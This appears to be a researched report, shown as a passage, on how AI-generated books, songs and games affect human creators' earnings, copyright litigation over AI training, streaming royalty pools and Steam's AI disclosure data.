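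Among books that sold at least one copy, average launch revenue per book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven, so poorly selling AI books alone do not explain the decline. It rose 35% in the eighth genre, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text reached that genre last and remained least common there.

Price cuts are an unlikely cause. Revenue in the sample grew faster than the number of copies sold, which implies the average price per copy rose about 22% over the three years.

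Fantasy and horror are the nearest thing the study has to a comparison group. If readers had lost interest in self-published fiction in general, revenue in those genres should have fallen too. But a fashion for fantasy would also raise revenue in that genre, and it would keep the AI share low if it drew in more human writers. With only eight genres in the study, one such fashion could explain much of the result.

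The timing fits dilution less well. Revenue per book rose in all three groups from 2023 to 2024, while AI books were spreading, and only then fell below its 2023 level. The data also begin after ChatGPT's release, so nobody can use them to check for parallel trends before it, or to tell whether launch revenue was already falling or how much it normally varies from year to year.

Authors can also move between groups. Reimers and Waldfogel found that more successful authors had started using AI. If a popular novelist uses a chatbot to rewrite a few scenes, her book is no longer in the group with no AI text, and that group's average falls even though no author has lost readers. Books with a small amount of AI text earned slightly less than the average book, which suggests this effect is small.

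Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that human books held about 88% of the top 25 places among sampled titles in the months and genres with the fewest AI books, compared with about 63% where AI books were most common. Some of that drop is to be expected, because if a third of the books in a genre contain AI text, human books will hold fewer places even if readers choose at random. The top 25 also has the same number of places whether the market is growing or shrinking, so human books can lose places without losing sales.

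The researchers describe their comparisons as "associational", which seems right, because the comparisons show that earnings and AI exposure are correlated but don't establish that one caused the other. The evidence is enough to make dilution the leading explanation in this market, but too limited to estimate how much human authors lost to AI.

### The sales data and the detector

One of the Big Five publishers supplied the sales figures under an agreement that forbids their release, so outsiders can rerun the code but not check the data. Large publishers have an interest in the result, because their trade association is backing the authors and newspapers suing OpenAI. The researchers chose the sample without knowing which books contained AI text, which limits possible bias in the selection.

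How the publisher got its figures matters more. Amazon doesn't publish sales of individual books, so the figures for other companies' titles are presumably estimates. If they are based on sales rank, they could show dilution where there is none. Suppose the whole market grows and new books push a novel from rank 5,000 to rank 6,000, though it sells as many copies as before. A formula that always assigns the same sales to the same rank would record a loss.

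Detector errors are a smaller concern. The detector's developer reports that it wrongly flags 0.04% of human texts and misses 0.14% of AI ones. A book counts as having no AI text only if the detector flags none of its passages. If every novel had 200 passages, each with a 0.04% chance of a false flag, about 8% of fully human novels would land in the light AI group. This would happen in both 2023 and 2025, so it could not produce a fall between them. Random false flags would almost never cover 25% of a book.

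AI text that the detector misses could bias the result if the misses are concentrated in certain books. If they were spread evenly, an entirely AI-written novel would still have more than 80% of its passages flagged, even at the 18% miss rate that Epoch AI found for imitated styles. But a producer who finds a way past the detector will probably use it for the whole book, which will then be counted as human. If such books became more common by 2025 and sold badly, their poor sales would explain part of the measured fall in human revenue.

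### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay a monthly fee to read as many of the enrolled books as they like, so they can try an unknown author without paying extra. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that AI novels competed better in genres where more titles are in the programme. Human books had a larger share of sales than AI books everywhere, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in these genres, after adjusting for how common AI books were. Their lead in revenue was 8.4 points smaller.

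This comparison rests on very few genres. The researchers ranked the eight genres by their share of Kindle Unlimited titles, dropped the middle ones and compared the highest with the lowest. They do not claim that the subscription caused the difference, and readers of the genres with the highest shares may instead be less choosy.

AI books can also reduce what human authors earn from the subscription. Amazon pays for subscription reading from a monthly fund, according to how many pages subscribers read. Suppose the fund is $1,000 and subscribers read 200,000 pages, so each page earns half a cent. If AI books add 50,000 pages and Amazon leaves the fund unchanged, each page earns 0.4 cents. A human author whose subscribers read as many of her pages as before loses 20% of her subscription income. The study's revenue figure does not reflect this loss because it multiplies every copy by the book's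 price, whether the reader bought it or borrowed it.

### Rare phrases in bestselling AI novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether the successful AI novels share unusual phrases with existing books. They looked for runs of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture." They then measured how much of each novel's text consists of such phrases.

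| Group | Average share of text in rare phrases |
|---|---|
| Top 50 novels with substantial AI text | 45.0% |
| Top 50 self-published novels with no AI text | 37.7% |
| Top 200 novels with substantial AI text | 41.6% |
| Top 200 self-published novels with no AI text | 37.2% |
| 200 novels from literary prize lists | 19.1% |

Among the top 200 AI novels, a book with ten times the revenue of another had, on average, 7.6 percentage points more of its text in rare phrases. Human novels showed no clear link between rare phrases and revenue. But the difference between the AI and human results just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that rare phrases go with higher revenue only in AI novels.

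The overlap does not prove that the models copied anything. Human bestsellers in these genres score almost twice as high as the prize-list novels, so the measure partly reflects the stock phrases of genre fiction. The researchers say their measure cannot trace any passage to a particular book. They also note that a rare phrase may not have come from a human author. For example, if the same model wrote two novels and one is in Google Books, a shared simile would count as overlap even though neither book took it from a person. Even an exact match would usually be too short to infringe, since US copyright does not protect short phrases.

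### Steady output and falling revenue

Reimers and Waldfogel found that established authors' output held steady, but their revenue per book could still have fallen. A novelist who used to earn $5,000 from each launch may keep writing at $4,000 because she enjoys it, has a series to finish or has no better-paid alternative. Dilution can therefore go on for some time before it causes any crowding out.

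Reimers and Waldfogel also found that average usage of human-written ebooks stayed roughly constant through 2025, which is harder to reconcile with the fall in launch revenue that Chakrabarty and colleagues found. The two studies measure different things. Reimers and Waldfogel cover all kinds of ebooks, including many that never sell, and project ratings over six years. Chakrabarty and colleagues cover genre fiction that sold at least one copy, over 90 days. Genre fiction could be declining while other categories hold steady, or new books could be selling more slowly at first and catching up later. One of the measures could also be wrong. Sales records for human authors' books from before 2023 would help settle this, but neither study has them.

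### Market dilution in copyright law

AI companies copy millions of books to train their models, and many authors have sued them for it. The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) explains that US courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

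A novelist can sue over the copying of her book during training, but not over a rival romance that copies nothing from hers, however many readers it takes. The market dilution argument concerns the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Under this argument, if the training copy lets a model flood her market with competitors, that harm should count against fair use, even if no single AI novel infringes her rights.

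Thirteen authors sued Meta over the training of its models in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In his June 2025 ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that generative AI could "flood the market" with works made in a tiny fraction of the usual time, and that fair use usually does not cover copying that greatly reduces authors' ability to earn money. He still ruled for Meta because the authors had hardly argued the point and, in a passage quoted by the law firm MWE, "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record". The US Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in a draft report that spring.

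Within days of that ruling, another judge in the same district court rejected the theory in a case against Anthropic. According to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, the judge did not accept competition from non-infringing AI works as market harm.

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as the evidence that was missing from Kadrey. Chhabria had asked whether AI and human books compete in the same markets, how much this affects sales, and whether the effect will grow. The study shows clearly that they compete, but its evidence on the other two questions is only suggestive. A plaintiff would still have to connect the evidence to one defendant, since the AI novels in the sample could have come from any company's model. A court might also ask whether a model trained only on licensed books would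 have flooded the market just as much. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that copyright law offers nothing to authors whose books the company never copied, even if they lose the same sales.

Many critics think the dilution theory is wrong however good the evidence is. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, quotes the Authors Alliance, the writers' group that published her article, calling dilution "ordinary competition". She also quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, copyright gives its author, Julia Quinn, no right to keep those books off the market. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are a poor fit for a harm that falls on authors collectively. Unlike some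 critics, he accepts that a less direct kind of substitution might count in the right circumstances.

An article in Lawfare objects that courts would be guessing, because new media have often enlarged the markets they entered. The objection is fair, and it cannot be settled by the study of self-published novels, which includes no books from before 2023. The principle is harder to dismiss, because if copyright exists to keep writing worthwhile, a drop in authors' earnings matters whether it comes from a pirated copy or from ten thousand substitutes. But the same reasoning would count against any copying that helps new competitors, including copying by human writers who learn from the books they read.

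The next major ruling is likely to come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined lawsuits of newspapers, authors and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. Kang counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither, and at least 44 of them discuss dilution. In one, entertainment unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would leave genre novelists "more worried" about being replaced on Amazon.

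In a statement filed on September 1, the US government supported fair use and called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). OpenAI argues in its motion in the book cases that the law does not recognise this kind of harm.

Two California cases raise the same issue. In the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the judge seemed open to fair use at a hearing on October 21, but nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* (2026). In the second case, authors are suing Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) dates the summary judgment hearing to December 18.

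The first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected a fair use defence on September 29, 2026, but its decision may not help novelists much. The defendant, Ross Intelligence, had used case summaries from the legal publisher Westlaw to build a rival search tool. Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the tool did not generate text and competed directly with Westlaw.

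### When paying creators speeds up displacement

If authors win, AI companies may have to pay for the books they train on. Payment would raise authors' income but might not protect their sales. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), Luo, Manzoor and colleagues build a theoretical model of a site that sells creators' work alongside an AI generator trained on it, as Shutterstock and Adobe Stock do.

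The model has two creators, one better than the other, and buyers whose tastes lie somewhere between the two styles. A human work rarely matches a buyer's taste exactly, while the AI's output always does. The site sets one price for human works and another for AI works. Each creator has costs to cover, and if she leaves, the site loses her training data and its AI gets worse.

The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented market of 1,000 buyers. A perfectly matched work is worth $4 to a buyer if it comes from the weaker creator, $6 if it comes from the stronger one and $5 if it comes from the AI. The site gives creators half of the revenue from their own sales. Under the payment rule, they also split half of the AI revenue equally.

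| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human work | $2.50 | $3.00 | $5.50 |
| Price of an AI work | none sold | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 350 | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 0 | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $188 | $150 | $1,188 |
| Stronger creator's income | $438 | $450 | $1,325 |
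| Site's income | $625 | $3,600 | $2,513 |

If the site doesn't share AI revenue with creators, it has to keep human works cheap enough for the weaker creator to cover her costs, $150 in this example, or she will leave and take her data with her. If it does share the revenue, her portion is enough to keep her. The site can then raise the price of human works to $5.50 and move almost everyone to the AI, which earns it more per sale. The weaker creator no longer sells anything, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before. Both creators are much richer, but buyers are worse off because the site charges them the AI work's full value.

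The site in this example earns less when it pays creators, so it would pay them only if the law required it. The result depends on the site setting the price of human works. Amazon's authors set their own prices, and most AI novels come from outside tools, so the model describes stock image sites better than the ebook market. It also assumes that creators who leave take their data with them, but a company might keep using an AI it had already trained. Luo and colleagues find that demand for human work can recover if prompting the AI takes enough effort. If the site pays according to how much each creator's data improves the AI, creators whose data helps little may leave.

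## AI songs on streaming services

Subscribers to a music streaming service pay a flat monthly fee to play whatever they like, so musicians split a pool of money, much as authors in Kindle Unlimited do. Musicians without a record company reach these services through distributors, which deliver almost anyone's songs for a small fee. AI books made up 53% of new ebooks in 2025 and drew perhaps 12% of usage, and the gap between supply and usage is much wider for AI songs.

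The best figures come from the French service Deezer. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were faked to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real people's plays of AI songs make up 0.3% of all streams.

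Part of this gap arises because the upload figure covers only new songs, while the streaming figure includes decades of older music. If a quarter of all listening went to songs from the past two years, when nearly all the AI tracks arrived, AI songs would have 1.2% of non-fraudulent listening to recent music. That is still far below their share of uploads, which is about half.

Fraud explains much of the rest. Spotify's yearly payouts for music grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024, and Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* says these sums attract bad actors. A million plays of one unknown song look more suspicious than a thousand plays each of a thousand songs, so a fraudster needs many songs but doesn't need anyone to enjoy them. Deezer calls fraud the main purpose of uploading AI tracks, but its evidence is about plays, not uploaders. A few bot operators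 could produce most of the plays while hobbyists with no audience upload most of the tracks.

Deezer's successive announcements also allow a rough check for crowding out. The November figures below come from Deezer (2025), and the later ones come from Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
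|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |

AI uploads to Deezer rose by half over five months, while the number of other tracks hardly changed. This is no sign that AI songs are crowding out human-made ones, but the period is short, and the other tracks include songs made partly with AI and any AI songs that Deezer missed.

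### How Deezer finds AI tracks and limits their reach

Deezer's detector looks for signatures that song generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the audio. In August 2025, Deezer's researchers acknowledged that the detector could recognise songs from only certain generators and that people could get around it, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer has since said that the detector can also recognise songs from some generators it wasn't trained on. In July 2026, the company told the French broadcaster RTL that it filters out 99.9% of AI music.

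When the detector flags a track, Deezer labels it and removes it from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Before the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that hides AI music from search results. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that Deezer also began deleting AI tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody has played for six months.

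AI songs therefore get 1% to 3% on a service that refuses to promote them. If recommendations and playlists drive a third of listening, and AI songs would be as popular there as in the music people pick themselves, lifting the ban would raise genuine listening to AI songs from 0.3% to 0.45%. The effect could be larger, because someone who hears a song in a playlist may save it and play it for years. Still, the ban would have to suppress demand enormously to explain most of the gap.

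People who switch to Deezer from other services give a hint of how common AI songs are elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of the general public, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. A small share of AI songs could produce the 57% figure. If each newcomer brought 500 songs, one AI track in every 600 would be enough. A detector that wrongly flagged one human song in 600 would have the same effect, and the 99.9% figure does not rule this out because it does not cover false positives.

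### Spotify and the other services

Spotify is far larger, with 761 million users, but it has not published upload figures like Deezer's, according to The Next Web's *Spotify will badge AI artist profiles*. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, reports that Spotify removed more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations in 2026, identifying them partly by how often listeners skip them. Spotify also deleted more than 75 million spam tracks in the year to September 2025. Neither number is a count of AI songs, since people also make spam without AI, and an AI song that listeners enjoy may stay in the recommendations.

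Since mid-September 2026, Spotify has put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles that appear to present a photorealistic AI-generated person as the artist. Spotify does not recommend music from these profiles by default. The badge concerns the artist's identity, so a real person can upload fully generated songs under her own name without getting one. Spotify relies on voluntary credits to show how the music was made.

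Apple Music is introducing labels for songs in which AI played a material role, according to Absolute Label Services' *How Spotify & Apple Music Are Increasing AI Transparency*. Tidal has gone furthest by paying nothing for fully AI-generated tracks, while Spotify pays standard royalties on legitimate streams of such tracks.

There is less evidence on the supply of AI songs outside Deezer. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) covers a study of July releases that counted any music that used AI. *Dream machine* cites a Music Ally report that 56.9% of new independent songs in China are AI-generated. A better count may come from a lawsuit in which the record companies Universal and Sony asked a court in October 2026 to make the distributor DistroKid reveal how many AI songs it sends to streaming services (Houghton, *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid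 To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, 2026).

Universal is also suing DistroKid, alleging that the distributor floods streaming services with AI slop while posing as an ally against it. The suit also alleges that DistroKid kept distributing unauthorised sped-up and slowed-down versions of Universal's recordings. Boles (2026), in *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*, reports that DistroKid asked the court on December 4 to dismiss the case and called the claim that it lacks adequate filtering "flat-out wrong".

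### Dividing the royalty pool

Most services pay pro rata, which means each song's share of the royalty pool equals its share of all streams. If a service has a pool of €100 million and 200 million of its 10 billion streams are of AI tracks, those tracks receive 2% of the pool, or €2 million.

The service first removes the fake plays. If 85% of the AI streams are fraudulent and the service catches them all, it removes 170 million, leaving 30 million AI streams and 9.8 billion others. It then divides €100 million by these 9.83 billion streams, which gives about 1.02 cents per stream. AI tracks receive about €0.3 million and all other songs about €99.7 million. The money goes to record companies and distributors, who pay musicians according to their contracts.

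AI tracks would have received €2 million if the service had caught none of the fake plays, and about €1.2 million if it had caught half. Musicians' current losses therefore depend much more on how well services detect fraud than on how many people like AI songs.

That would change if AI songs attracted a real audience. The table assumes that the pool stays at €100 million and that the service removes all the fraud.

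| AI share of honest listening | AI tracks receive | Other songs receive | Pool growth that would make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | €0.3 million | €99.7 million | 0.3% |
| 10% | €10 million | €90 million | 11% |
| 20% | €20 million | €80 million | 25% |

Market expansion helps human creators much less when royalties come from a shared pool. A subscriber who plays AI rain sounds all night, and would otherwise have played nothing, still moves money away from musicians because she pays the same fee. AI songs would have to bring in new subscribers or justify a higher price to offset this.

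Tidal's rule prevents the loss, since human musicians would keep the whole pool even if AI songs had 20% of listening. But it makes detection errors more harmful to musicians. If Deezer wrongly flags a musician's song, she loses recommendations, whereas on Tidal she would lose all her income from the song.

### Whether listeners can tell

AI songs are unlikely to reach 10% or 20% of listening if people find them obviously worse than human music. Deezer's best-known figure is evidence that people don't. In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries online, and 97% could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test with two AI songs and one real one.

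The 3% success rate is far below chance, so the listeners weren't simply guessing. If they had to label each song as AI or human, guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If they only had to pick out the human song, guessing would succeed a third of the time. Unless many of them answered "don't know", something about these songs probably misled them, and a different three songs could have given a very different number.

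In the study *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), listeners heard one AI song and one by an independent artist and had to say which was which. The human songs came from a collection that predates commercial song generators. When the researchers paired songs at random, listeners did no better than guessing. They did better when the two songs were similar, perhaps because a shared style makes flaws in the vocals or the sound easier to notice.

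In *Melody or Machine* (2025), people compared pairs of songs and chose the one that sounded more realistic. The study converted their choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Songs from some generators, including Udio and Riffusion, scored above human songs. Udio songs made for the study scored 1,093, against 887 for Udio songs from an earlier collection, which implies that listeners would choose the newer song as more realistic about 77% of the time. But sounding realistic doesn't mean a song will find an audience, since most human songs also sound realistic and hardly anyone plays them.

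A few AI acts have found an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a band with no real members, built up a large following on Spotify in 2025 before the public knew what it was. According to Consequence's *Spotify to Label AI Artists with AI Persona Badge*, Sienna Rose released ten albums between September and December 2025, and three of her songs reached Spotify's Viral 50, a chart of fast-spreading songs, before people questioned whether she was an AI act. Both succeeded while listeners could take them for people, and AI labels may change how people judge a song. Curiosity about AI music has also fallen slightly, with 61% of streaming users in Deezer's 2026 survey saying they would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once, down 5 points in a year.

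### Musicians' income

No study seems to have followed musicians' earnings as closely as Chakrabarty and colleagues followed novels. The most prominent number is a forecast by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers. They estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Deezer took part in the study and still cites it.

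Deezer's data give little support to the streaming part of that forecast so far. With a fixed royalty pool, musicians would lose a quarter of their streaming income only if AI songs had a quarter of non-fraudulent listening. If the 85% fraud rate still holds, AI songs have between 0.15% and 0.45%, and that share would have to grow more than fiftyfold by 2028 to reach a quarter. But Deezer restricts AI songs more than most services do, so losses elsewhere could be larger.

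Musicians also earn money from adverts, films, online videos and background music for shops, which Deezer's figures don't cover. A video maker who generates a backing track doesn't visit a streaming service or music library to find one, just as some picture buyers no longer visit iStock. Buyers of such music often want something cheap and unobtrusive, so displacement is probably greatest in these markets, although they are also where there is the least evidence.

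### Licensing deals

The three largest record companies disagree about whether to work with Suno, the best-known song generator. Universal and Sony have no deal with Suno, according to Schwarzkopp's *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026), which leaves Warner as the one that has licensed its music. Suno presents its latest model, v6, as the product of a partnership with the music industry. Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026) reports that Universal and Sony accuse Suno of using a roundabout method to train v6 on unlicensed music. They sued again on September 18, 2026, over 60,202 recordings, after the judge in their first case said that these belonged in a separate one, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). In Germany, Suno is considering an appeal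 after a Munich court ruled against it in a case brought by GEMA, a collecting society.

Universal licenses music for AI tools on its own terms. It and Kobalt, a large independent music publisher, have signed agreements with Spotify for a tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of songs by artists and songwriters who choose to take part. Subscribers will pay extra for the tool, which adds new money, whereas an ordinary AI song takes a share of the existing royalty pool. Neither announcement gives the rates. The tool will probably do little for musicians whose songs fans don't want to remix.

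Licensing can also weaken musicians' position in later negotiations. *What's a Credit Worth* (2026) models an AI company that offers each creator a fixed fee, a royalty or both. Creators prefer steady income, so they discount an uncertain royalty in proportion to its variance. They accept any offer worth at least as much as they could earn without licensing. Suppose a songwriter earns €10,000 a year independently and turns down a fixed fee of €8,000. Other songwriters accept, the AI improves, and its songs take some of her listeners, so her independent income falls to €7,000. She would now accept the €8,000, although it leaves her €2,000 a year worse off than before anyone signed.

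## AI-made content in games sold on Steam

Steam, the main online shop for PC games, requires developers to declare AI content and shows the declaration on the game's page. Amazon collects similar declarations from authors but doesn't show them to customers, and Spotify relies on voluntary credits. Steam's public declarations let anyone count AI games and compare them with others. Sales figures are private, so researchers again rely on reviews. Each reviewer either recommends a game or doesn't, so the reviews show how many people reviewed it and what percentage recommended it.

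### The disclosure rule

Valve, which runs Steam, introduced its rule on AI content in January 2024. It said the change would let it release "the vast majority of games" that use AI, according to Game Developer. Valve's *Content Survey*, the form that developers complete before a game's release, splits AI content into two kinds. Pre-generated content is art, code, sound or other material made with AI tools during development. Live-generated content is what a model produces while someone plays, such as a character's replies. Developers who use live generation must also describe the guardrails that stop it producing illegal material. Valve does not accept adult-only sexual games with live generation.

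Valve narrowed its AI disclosure form in January 2026. The new wording, quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), focuses on content that ships with the game and reaches players, such as artwork, sound, story and translation, and no longer on "efficiency gains" from AI tools. PC Gamer notes that marketing material still counts. A studio that used AI to write all its code can now leave the section blank.

As on the stock image marketplace, the label does not show how much AI a developer used. *My Summer Car* has AI paintings on the walls of one house, but it carries the same kind of label as a game whose pictures were all generated from prompts. The game has sold 2.5 million copies, according to Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*. Unlike the marketplace's contributors, developers have a reason not to disclose AI use, because they may lose buyers if they do.

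### How many new games carry the label

Ichiro Lambe of the research firm Totally Human Media counted about 1,000 games on Steam labelled as using generative AI in April 2024 and 7,818 in mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By then a fifth of the year's new releases had the label. *Three years of AI on Steam*, a census of 53,597 games by the blogger fragwyz, put that share at about one in three by mid-2026 and projected that it would reach half in 2027 or 2028.

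*Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026) describes a Reddit user's count of about 63,600 games, which found that 49.9% of games released in October 2026 disclosed generative AI use, up from 26.4% a year earlier. The yearly totals below come from the tracking site SteamDB, as reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Release year | New games | With AI label | Share | Without label |
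|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to December 1 | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

A separate count in GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which leaves out adult-only games, gives 11%, 20% and 41%.

Games labelled as containing AI content account for about nine-tenths of the growth since 2024, roughly the same share as AI books account for on Amazon. The number of games without the label rose slightly, even with a month of 2026 left to count, so the count shows no sign that AI games are crowding out others. But some unlabelled games contain AI material that their developers did not declare, and since January 2026 developers have not had to declare AI code, so the number of games made without AI may have fallen.

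Most labelled games use AI for pictures. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, a live table that Totally Human Media keeps, shows that 65.6% of labelled games on sale list two-dimensional images. Store pages and other marketing come next at 28.9%, followed by music (17.2%), translation (17.0%) and code (13.9%). Only 2.2% generate content during play, and 0.8% use AI to design levels or worlds.

fragwyz compared the declarations of 138 labelled games that had at least 1,000 reviews with those of 400 that had fewer than 50. AI art appeared in 72% of the unsuccessful games and 57% of the successful ones. The successful games were three times as likely to list AI voices or translation. Those are things a studio adds to a game it already expects to sell in several countries, so the pattern probably says more about budgets than about which uses of AI players like.

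### Game Oracle's estimate of lost reviews

Burton (2025), of the market data firm Game Oracle, tried to estimate in *AI in Games* how using AI affects a game's sales. The sample contains 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, excluding spam, and 17.9% of them had the AI label. Burton counted each game's reviews in its first month, when most games make most of their sales. Notebookcheck's *Study suggests AI is hurting video game sales* gives the raw figures.

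| | With AI label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Average reviews in the first month | 4 | 7 |
| Games with no reviews | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| Positive reviews, games with at least 100 reviews | 84.6% | 88.3% |

After adjusting for differences between AI games and unlabelled games, Game Oracle concluded that AI games got 52.6% fewer reviews. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* contrasts this with the raw figures, where unlabelled games had only "slightly more reviews". But the raw figures were 4 reviews for AI games and 7 for unlabelled games, a difference of 43%, so most of the gap was there before the adjustment.

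To make the adjustment, Burton drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each factor to whatever it is thought to influence. A factor with arrows to both AI use and review counts can create a false link between them. Burton then compared games that were similar on these factors, including whether they had a publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game.

The gap can grow when games with the same publishing status are compared, as an invented example shows. Suppose games with a publisher get 40 reviews without AI and 20 with it, while self-published games get 10 and 5. AI halves the reviews in both groups. If 30% of the AI games and 20% of the others have a publisher, the AI games average 9.5 reviews and the others average 16, a gap of only 41%. The overall gap is smaller than 50% because more of the AI games have a publisher, and games with a publisher get more reviews.

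### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The adjustment covers only what Burton measured. According to a Game Oracle test quoted by PC Gamer, an unmeasured cause would have to raise the odds of using AI 2.7 times and also cut reviews by 22%, independently of publisher and experience, to explain the result away.

Those numbers can't be right if they mean what they appear to mean. A cause that cuts reviews by 22% could produce a gap of at most 22%, and only if every AI game had it and no other game did. With odds of 2.7, the gap would be about 6%. The 22% may be a different statistic, such as the share of the unexplained variation in review counts that the hidden cause would have to account for, which is a common way to report the result of this kind of test.

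A small budget could be a hidden cause of both AI use and low review counts. A developer who can't afford an illustrator is more likely to generate pictures, and also less likely to pay for adverts, a good trailer or six more months of polish. According to Notebookcheck, Game Oracle accepts that it could not measure budget, marketing and production quality cleanly. As a hypothetical example, 40% of games without AI and 64% of AI games might have tiny budgets (about 2.7 times the odds), and a tiny budget might cut reviews by three quarters. Budgets alone would then leave AI games with 26% fewer reviews, and the remaining effect of AI would be a 36% reduction instead of 53%. A cut of three quarters is plausible on Steam, where one game may get three reviews and another 30,000.

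Hidden AI use could bias the estimate too. If developers of polished games tend not to disclose their AI art, those games' sales raise the average of the unlabelled group and make the labelled games look worse.

Tech4Gamers' *AI Use In Games Leads To 40-60% Drop In Sales, Study Reveals* reports losses of 40% to 60% among games from strong, established studios and little effect on games from inexperienced ones. Game Oracle suggests that nobody was going to buy the weak games anyway. That is plausible, since a game that would have had two reviews could lose few sales. But if the weak games lose little, it's odd that the average loss for the whole sample, 53%, falls inside the range for strong studios. The few games with many reviews may dominate the average, or established studios may turn to AI art when a project is already in trouble, which would hurt sales with or without the label.

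Even a perfect adjustment would not show why players stayed away. Burton asked about the total effect of using AI, which includes worse-looking art as well as any dislike of the label. Calling the whole loss an "AI stigma", as Game Oracle does, assumes that dislike of the label explains most of it. Separating the two effects would take experiments in which people see identical work with and without a label.

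fragwyz's census gives some support for the size of the gap. AI games reached 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games released in the same month. This comparison does not adjust for publisher or experience, so the same hidden causes could be at work in it. The ratio has not improved in two years, although image generators have become far better in that time. If poor pictures were the main problem, it should have started to close.

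### Review scores

Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*. In a checked subsample of Steam games with the label, the median game had 85.9% positive reviews, which they describe as typical of the whole catalogue. Both have a stake in the subject, as Madanamootoo co-founded Gamers Home, which uses AI to write production plans for independent developers, and Alla co-founded Kairos AI. They acknowledge Madanamootoo's conflict of interest, and the review data are public.

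Their figure for AI games is within about a point of Game Oracle's 84.6%, but the two differ on how other games score. The gap was 3.7 points in Game Oracle's data, among games with at least 100 reviews, and 6 points (77% against 83%) in the Reddit count, among games with at least 50.

A game can lose half its buyers without its review score changing. Suppose 5,000 people would buy a game and 100 of them would review it, 86 favourably. If the AI label puts off half the buyers and the other 2,500 leave 50 reviews, 43 of them favourable, the score is still 86%. If the people who stayed away were also the most likely to complain, the score would rise. A review score measures only how satisfied the buyers were, so it leaves out people who dislike AI enough to avoid the game. A normal score is therefore compatible with Game Oracle's 53%, and it is weak evidence that the market has accepted AI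 games.

Among AI games with enough reviews for a meaningful score, the score rules out the possibility that most are unplayable junk that tricked people into buying. Buyers would have said so in their reviews, and most did not. This excludes the fifth of AI games that nobody reviewed.

### What players write

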